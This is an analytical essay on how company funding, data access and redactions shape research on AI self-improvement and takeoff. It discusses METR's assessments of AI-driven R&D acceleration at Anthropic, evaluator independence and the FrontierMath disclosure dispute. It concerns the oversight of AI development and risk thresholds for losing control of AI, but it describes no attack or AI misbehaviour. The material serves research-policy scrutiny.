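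Company researchers may be more confident because they know more. They use models that outsiders have not seen, and a former company researcher told the interviewers that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. If this is the main reason, academics should move towards the companies' view as more evidence becomes public.

Self-selection could produce the same difference. Some interviewees said "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the leading companies. Those people would have expected fast progress before any company paid them, so their salaries could not have caused their opinions.

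Self-interest is also a plausible explanation. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. But academics also face pressures. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Former employees might help separate these explanations, because they keep much of their inside knowledge after their salaries stop. The four in the study had mixed views. But some people leave because they disagree with the company, and others keep their shares, so the views of even a much larger group would be hard to interpret.

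The classification of the answers adds further doubt. Field and colleagues had Claude sort each interviewee's position into categories for the charts comparing the groups, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies whose staff they studied. Their sample prompt also told the model what kind of organisation the interviewee worked for, whereas the researchers who classified the sugary-drinks reviews did not know about the funding. There is no evidence that this distorted the results, but a repeat study could easily leave out the type of employer. Most of the people invited did not take part, and those who did may have had stronger opinions. Field and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot and do not claim to represent AI researchers in general.

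### How to measure a funding effect in research on self-improvement

Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method by having different funders pay for tests of the same models on the same tasks. Suppose companies A and B each fund a team to measure how much both companies' models speed up a set of AI research tasks. The results below are hypothetical.

| Who pays | Speed-up with A's model | Speed-up with B's model | Lead of A's model |
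|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Company B | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Neither company | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

The lead of A's model changes by 0.5 depending on which company pays. With enough repeated tests to rule out chance, that would be good evidence of a funding effect. The last row, from an independent team, is needed because A and B compete with each other but share an interest in showing that AI speeds up research. Both might overstate the benefit, and comparing their results would not reveal this. In this example, the independent team finds a smaller speed-up for both models.

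Researchers testing for a funding effect would have to write down which answer would suit each funder before seeing any results. A high speed-up can both help and hurt a company, so anyone who chose the "favourable" answer afterwards could find bias in almost any result. The researchers would also need a list of every test that each team started, because a company could create a funding effect just by not publishing disappointing results.

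An analysis of existing studies would be cheaper, but there may not be enough of them. Suppose that 50% of independent studies and 67% of company-funded ones conclude that AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same ratio Cochrane found for conclusions in medicine. Analysts would need about 130 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About a dozen in each group would be enough for a gap as large as the one in the sugary-drinks reviews. An early analysis of the RSI literature could therefore detect a very large funding effect, but would probably miss one of the size found in medicine.

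Another approach, suggested by Bosten and Kleinberg, is to compare researchers' work before and after they join a company. For RSI, analysts could compare their forecasts. If people who joined a company came to expect fully automated AI research five years sooner, and similar people who stayed outside came to expect it four years sooner over the same period, joining would account for at most one year of the change. The comparison with outsiders matters because forecasts also change as AI improves.

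That would still not show whether the extra year came from inside knowledge or from a stake in the company, since a new employee gains both at once. To separate the two, analysts could survey outside evaluators who see a company's internal data but own no shares, and employees who own shares but never see the data. If only the evaluators came to share the company researchers' views, inside knowledge would be the better explanation. If only the employees did, the cause would more likely be money or the company's culture.

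## How can funding steer which questions about takeoff get studied?

A funding effect appears in the conclusions of finished studies, but funding can also influence which studies researchers carry out. Readers are less likely to notice this second influence because they cannot compare a published result with one that nobody looked for. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies influence which studies get done, mostly with examples from social media. Few of the methods involve fraud, and each could also occur in research on RSI, although the documented examples there are fewer and milder.

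### Findings that companies keep or choose to publish

The simplest method is for a company to withhold an inconvenient finding. In the late 1970s, Exxon's researchers accurately predicted global warming, but the company did not disclose their predictions. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

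An AI company learns about the pace of its own research through its daily work. Hypothetically, it could find shortly before a share sale that its models had stopped helping with the hardest problems, or shortly before a launch that they had passed a safety threshold, and not publish the result. Companies do hold relevant results that the public has not seen. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on unpublished results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

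Companies may also withhold results for safety reasons. After METR's later study of Anthropic's pace, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. The two positions are compatible if companies publish how much faster they are going but not how.

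A company can also publish only its favourable results. Facebook employees published a study in which a change to the platform appeared to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on changes that failed. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this "tobacco strategy", in which an industry funds many studies, publishes the favourable ones and promotes independent research that agrees with it.

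Suppose AI has had no effect on a company's pace of research, and the company tracks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an acceleration by luck. The chance that at least one will show it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company published only that measure, the paper's conclusion that AI had sped up research would be false even though every number in it was correct.

There is evidence that companies choose which measures of RSI to publish, but not that they hide the unfavourable ones. The figures differ enormously, partly because they describe different things. Besides its figure of eight times as much code, Anthropic reported that the median respondent among 130 research staff estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it. Its best model made a small training program run about 52 times faster on a fixed test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic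 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about 2 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. In Anthropic's favour, it warned that its code figure almost certainly overstated productivity and that the staff estimates were probably somewhat high.

### Choices in the design of a study

Researchers who want a particular answer can choose the design most likely to produce it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta's research. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. A collaboration between Meta and academics on possible harms to elections used a stricter threshold. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but after a correction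 for testing many outcomes, the p-value was 0.076. The researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

Company research on recursive self-improvement has well-documented design problems. In the staff survey for its February risk report, Anthropic asked whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Anthropic also told staff that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

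Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their responses, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on outside evidence.

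All of these choices made the model look less capable, which supported the report's argument that the risk was low. Independent researchers can accidentally bias their designs in the same direction. In METR's own study of software developers, participants withheld some of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. A flawed design is therefore weak evidence of a funder's influence unless the flaws repeatedly favour the funder.

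### Industrial selection

A company can shift a field's findings without influencing any individual study. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection and illustrate it with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which would take years to find out. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. When one of these researchers, Robert Winkle, identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government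 advisory panels, and their method became standard.

A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with industry, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

Industrial selection can happen only if researchers use different methods, more productive researchers gain influence, and companies can choose whom they fund. Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers comparing two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each researcher's method had its own bias. A company paid for extra experiments by anyone whose method made the worse treatment look good enough, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The researchers responded rationally to the evidence and ignored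 who was paying them, but company funding still made them less likely to settle on the better treatment, and the effect grew with more funding.

The same thing could happen in research on self-improvement. Suppose ten groups measure how much AI speeds up AI research tasks, and each writes one paper a year. Five use well-specified tasks, such as making a program run faster, and find a 2x speed-up. The other five use messy tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next, and find a 1.2x speed-up. The average finding is 1.6x.

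A company then triples the output of the first five groups, which use well-specified tasks. They now write 15 of the 20 papers, and the average result rises to (15 × 2 + 5 × 1.2) ÷ 20 = 1.8, although no group's result has changed. As new groups replace the old ones, they choose each method in proportion to its share of the papers, so 75 of every 100 new groups use well-specified tasks. If the company triples the output of those 75 too, they write 225 papers while the other 25 groups write 25, so 90% of the papers use well-specified tasks.

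| Stage | Share of groups using well-specified tasks | Their share of papers | Average finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 50% | 50% | 1.60 |
| Company triples their output | 50% | 75% | 1.80 |
| New groups replace the old, and funding continues | 75% | 90% | 1.92 |
| New groups replace those in turn, and funding continues | 90% | 96% | 1.97 |

Ending the funding would not restore the original balance. If the company withdrew after the first replacement, three-quarters of the groups would still use well-specified tasks, so the average finding would stay at 1.8.

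Money from an independent source could make the imbalance worse. Suppose a public agency can pay for ten extra papers a year at the second stage in the table. If it funds only groups that already publish at least three papers a year, all the money goes to those the company supports, and their share rises from 75% to 83%. If it disregards company-funded papers, all ten groups look equally productive, and dividing the money evenly among them would reduce the share to 67%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations.

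One weakness of their model is that the company knows from the start which researchers' methods favour it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version in which the company has to learn this from results, and found that the company could still overturn the scientific consensus. Allocating other funding at random counteracted the bias. Both models show only that industrial selection can happen, not how common it is.

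The worked example also depends on readers giving every paper equal weight. Suppose a reader instead knows that well-specified tasks take up 30% of researchers' time and messy ones 70%. With AI, the work would take 0.3 ÷ 2 + 0.7 ÷ 1.2 = 0.73 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.4. The number of papers the company paid for would not change that estimate. But outsiders would probably need the company's data to find out how its researchers spend their time.

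Nobody appears to have documented industrial selection in research on RSI, but the conditions for it seem to exist. Researchers use very different measures, and scores on coding tasks are available much sooner than evidence that a whole research programme has become faster. Some technology companies also concentrate their support on a few academics. In a study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 10% of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. This concentration does not show that the companies chose those academics for their methods.

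### Accurate research that distracts

A company can also fund good research on causes of a problem other than its own product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise. Exercise does affect health, and the research may be excellent, but it draws attention away from sugary drinks. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% of which concerned a lack of physical activity and 10% highly processed food.

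Even a rational reader can be misled in this way. Suppose AI progress has accelerated, and the only possible causes are more computing power and AI's help with research, either of which would be enough on its own. Before the acceleration, a reader thought each had an independent 50% chance of being present, which made the chance of at least one 75%. Once progress accelerates, the reader should raise the chance that AI is helping to 50 ÷ 75 = 67%. A sound study then shows that computing power did increase. Since this explains the acceleration by itself, the chance that AI is also helping returns to 50%. If AI was in fact helping and nobody had money to study it, the reader is now further from the truth than before the study.

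No company has been documented using research on computing power in this way. In Anthropic's case, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty.

O'Connor and Freeborn also describe research that focuses on the harm a policy might do. A company that opposed a pause in AI development could fund studies of how much a pause would help foreign competitors. Governments would need to know that, but also what might happen without a pause.

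### Control over access

Researchers tend to study what they can get data on. For years, social media companies gave academics some information about what users posted and shared, but almost none about how the platforms' algorithms worked. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, this pushed research towards users' behaviour and away from product design. In a later collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experiment. The observer appointed to oversee the project called this "independence by permission".

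Restricted access affects what outsiders can conclude about RSI. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* relied mostly on public data and concluded that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Later that year, METR found a large acceleration using Anthropic's internal data. Progress in the meantime may explain some of the difference, but access also mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the scores of released models could support the view that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out.

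A company could use its control over access to steer research more deliberately. It might share records of how quickly its staff write code, but not of its leaders' discussions about whether to slow down. Researchers would then produce many papers on coding speed and few on how leaders make those decisions. This is only a possibility, and a company could have ordinary reasons for keeping such discussions private.

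### Which questions receive attention?

The closest measurement of this kind of steering comes from social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the papers they studied had industry ties. These ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the effects of the platforms themselves. Three other topics, including mental health, showed no clear imbalance. The researchers could not tell whether companies had changed academics' priorities or had supported academics whose priorities already suited them.

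One would expect companies that fund takeoff research to prefer questions with quick, numerical answers that help them improve or sell their products. They have less reason to pay for research that might show they should stop. The table compares this expectation with some existing work.

| Question | How well it suits company support | Examples of work |
|---|---|---|
| How well does AI perform on benchmarks and coding tasks? | Very well: results are quick and commercially useful | Anthropic's internal figures; Epoch AI's benchmark work for several companies |
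| How much has AI research accelerated? | Well, although the answer may bring regulation | METR's study of Anthropic |
| How could people slow or stop a takeoff? | Less well, unless the limits also bind competitors | On Anthropic's research agenda |
| Who should control a takeoff, and who would gain power? | Less well: the answer may be to limit the company's power | Anthropic's agenda asks who should be able to slow a takeoff |
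| Should anyone build self-improving AI? | Poorly: a negative answer would threaten the company's plans | Not among the agenda's questions on AI research |

In the Anthropic Institute's agenda, Anthropic (2026) asks how to measure the speed of AI research, how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and where people could intervene to slow one. It also asks whether governments or companies should have the power to do so, and offers paid four-month fellowships for work on such questions. The agenda shows that a company can be willing to raise at least some uncomfortable subjects. However, it only lists what Anthropic intends to study, and it includes questions about how to control self-improving AI but none about whether to build it.

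Nobody appears to have measured how much research each of these questions receives. An analyst could sort papers on RSI by question and compare those with company ties to those without. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because one good paper on how to stop a takeoff might be more useful than 50 new benchmarks.

### Do companies simply fund what they can measure?

A company could plausibly reply that it pays for research on coding speed because coding speed is easy to measure and useful to know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises industry's role in AI research, but it also points out that researchers tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure. It cites an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles.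 Company money may have contributed to that emphasis, but academic habits and the convenience of benchmarks could also produce it. The companies' explanation would be more convincing if researchers with no company ties favoured the same questions.

Researchers can answer some questions only with a company's help. METR (2026) tried to use Anthropic's published code figures to estimate how much AI increased the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. One version of the calculation gave a range of 2.33 to 2.66. But AI might write code twice as long as necessary, or researchers might use it to write programs of little value. METR noted that internal data could at least partly settle these doubts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration can give academics data they could not get otherwise, and they do not propose completely separating industry and universities.

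According to Holman's *What, Me Worry?* (2021), specialists in research policy generally consider such partnerships beneficial, while philosophers of science almost all regard them as corrosive. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports a similar split among studies of whether industry ties distort academic agendas. Many of those studies rely on interviews or surveys, which may miss influences on their choices that researchers don't notice.

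The companies' reply is strongest for questions about the current speed of AI research, because much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. It is a much weaker explanation for any neglect of questions about whether anyone should build self-improving AI, or who should have the power to stop it. Scholars can make considerable progress on those questions without company data, so governments and charities could fund the work.

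## How independent is a study when the company controls the data?

Outsiders need privileged access to measure how quickly a company is improving its unreleased models. This means the company gives them access to internal data, staff or unreleased models, usually under conditions. The most detailed study of this kind, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026. METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the evidence and decided how much of it the public could see.

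### What METR did and found

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about 15 key staff and studied internal records, including the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

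The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already reported a rate 1.7 times as fast in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

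The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 exaggerates the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

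Drawing on more than the index, most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by then, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa.

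AI may therefore account for only part of a doubling in pace. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the extra unit, the pace without that help would have been 1.2, so AI would have sped up research by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's lower figure of 1.3 implies a speed-up of about 1.2, and its upper figure of 3 implies about 2.1. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

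METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic controlled

METR took no payment for the study, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, so Anthropic could not change "about twice as fast" to suit its interests.

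Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The published version includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

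The redactions weaken some conclusions much more than others. Readers cannot recalculate the estimate of 1.9, because AECI relies on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but they can see how it changes under other assumptions. They have little beyond METR's word for the finding about bottlenecks, which matters more for takeoff because it concerns whether the acceleration will continue.

METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another competent team could have read the same documents and reached a different answer, and the public has no way to find out how different it might have been.

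Anthropic also influenced the study before METR wrote anything. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR therefore learned how to interpret the data partly from employees of the company it was assessing. Refusing their help would have been foolish, since METR believed they knew as much about measuring the acceleration as anyone at the company.

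Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this question, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. The company may have expected an unwelcome result, or it may have had an ordinary reason such as confidentiality. Either way, it could remove a question from an independent study, and readers learned of the change only because METR was free to disclose it.

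### Were the redactions justified?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the study came out, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in full. He said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

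The safety argument is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. A list of the techniques behind the speed-up would help a competitor. A single figure for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would help much less, although a competitor could still infer from it that there were large gains to look for. Outsiders do not know how much of each kind of evidence is missing, so they cannot judge whether Anthropic removed more than safety required. As Brinsa observes, METR reported Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it.

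The commercial reason for the redactions is honest, but it also involves a conflict of interest. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the study appeared, and the redacted forecasts would have interested investors as well as competitors. A company might well have removed the same pages whether it was worried only about safety or only about its share price, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

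Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a good reason to doubt that readers can rely on a confidential check of AI research the way investors rely on audited accounts without seeing every invoice. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity about six weeks before the study came out, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make the sort of standardised claims that an outsider can simply verify. METR had no equivalent of the agreed accounting rules for what counts as revenue. It had to decide for itself what counted as acceleration, and its alternative analyses of the index ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.

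Some remedies don't require publishing everything. Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study, and suggested that the US Congress should demand the full version. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could also read the 100 pages and report whether they supported METR's conclusions. McCandlish's argument about competitors would be a weak objection to such a review.

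### The May review had weaker rights but better outside evidence

Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, under formal terms that seemed to allow it less independence. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information. Because the two organisations were still testing the process, Anthropic could also veto publication.

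It used neither power. METR's review concluded that Anthropic's evidence, mainly the flawed staff survey, was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR could form its own view because the model under review, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been released. METR had run its own tests on the model, and after months of public use, no credible reports had emerged of it automating a risky field of science. Anyone else could check this evidence. In November, METR had a stronger right to publish its conclusions, but the most important models were unreleased, so it had far less outside evidence to compare with the company's.

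| | Review of May 2026 | Study of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Anthropic's risk report support its conclusion? | How much has AI research at Anthropic accelerated? |
| Material from Anthropic | A supplementary document and answers to questions | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Outside evidence | METR's own tests and months of public use | Little on the newest models |
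| Anthropic's power over publication | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction of any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A published criticism is weak evidence that a veto is harmless, since a vetoed review would never have appeared. The danger was smaller than usual here because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never come out. Anthropic also had fairly little to lose by allowing criticism from a reviewer who agreed with its main conclusion. It would have been a harder test if METR had judged the risk to be high, because Anthropic would have had more reason to use its veto.

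METR also handled corrections well. It showed Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, and Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR then published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for the expected changes and dropped two objections. METR recommended that readers use the original review, so that Anthropic could correct its mistakes without erasing the record of them.

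Two points METR made in May became more important in November. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still directed it. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were telling METR that AI was speeding up their research, mostly by assisting people. METR had also recommended that Anthropic report better early indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency during the later study, but Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version.

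### What only an insider could have noticed

The best argument for accepting restricted access comes from METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November study. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

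METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

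Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was well short of 2. Nobody outside could have learned from public data how close it was. METR found out because Anthropic had given it the private report, and Anthropic then allowed METR to publish the criticism. That is evidence of independence on both sides, even though Anthropic redacted so much from the main study.

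### Ties between METR and the company

Taking no payment does not remove every interest that an evaluator might have in pleasing a company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for financial auditors.

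The November study had a more specific conflict. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a sensible response, although it is easier for a reviewer to check what someone wrote than to notice which questions they decided not to press.

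Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two November reports. The criticism in those reports counts against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, because METR itself acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that expects to return has a reason to choose its disagreements carefully, even if the company never threatens it.

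Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for separate work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish.

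### Many forecasts, one restricted source

METR's result quickly influenced other people's forecasts. Zvi wrote that it had led many people to expect faster progress, and that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away. Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Before the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

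The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's report. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The timing and description fit METR's study of Anthropic. If that is the source, the forecast depends heavily on evidence that its readers cannot examine.

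Several figures that seem to confirm one another also rely on the same source. Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's estimate of 1.9 both use AECI, though METR added newer models. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated researchers' productivity starting from Anthropic's published figure for code, and some of his colleagues disputed the calculation. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He said this agreed with other methods, but the agreement is reassuring only to the extent that those methods use different data.

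Forecasters who rely on the same source can all make the same error. Suppose three forecasters each think that full automation of AI research is four years away at the old pace. If they all adopt METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup and assume that the pace then stays constant, they will all expect full automation in 4 ÷ 1.9 = 2.1 years. If the true speedup is 1.3-fold, the answer is 3.1 years, and if it is 3-fold, 1.3 years. Readers could not detect either error from the forecasters' agreement.

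Readers can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, or odds of 1 to 4, and that METR's result is twice as likely if this happens as if it doesn't. The result should raise the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the reader then sees three forecasts that rest on METR's result and treats each as further evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80%, and the extra 47 percentage points come entirely from counting the same result four times.

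Forecasters add their own analysis, such as a model of how research responds to extra effort, so their work still has value after METR has published. Readers need to know how much each forecast would change if the figure for Anthropic were 1.3 instead of 1.9, and forecasters can work that out without seeing confidential data.

New evidence would help most if it came from outside Anthropic. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing. That could reveal some of the missing measures, but it would come from the same company and probably use much of the same data. Public benchmarks are more independent, and in spring 2026 they gave a different impression. Todd reported that outside estimates placed Anthropic's model Mythos on the existing trend in Epoch's public index. However, public benchmarks cannot cover unreleased models. A study of OpenAI or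 Google DeepMind with similar access would cover them, and it would not be affected by errors peculiar to Anthropic's index or records.

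## What do researchers have to disclose, and does disclosure work?

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to tell readers that the company had removed material from its report. Epoch AI had less freedom under its 2024 agreement with OpenAI, which required Epoch to get permission before publicly naming OpenAI as the funder of its new mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath case

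Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, so they could not be in a model's training data, and models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). Epoch publicly named OpenAI as a supporter of the benchmark only after that announcement.

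In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

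According to Epoch AI's later, fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but a planned "holdout" of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

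Epoch AI had asked to name OpenAI before the November announcement but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 launch. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many never heard this. Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically, and promised to inform future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its *Funders* page now lists its company contracts.

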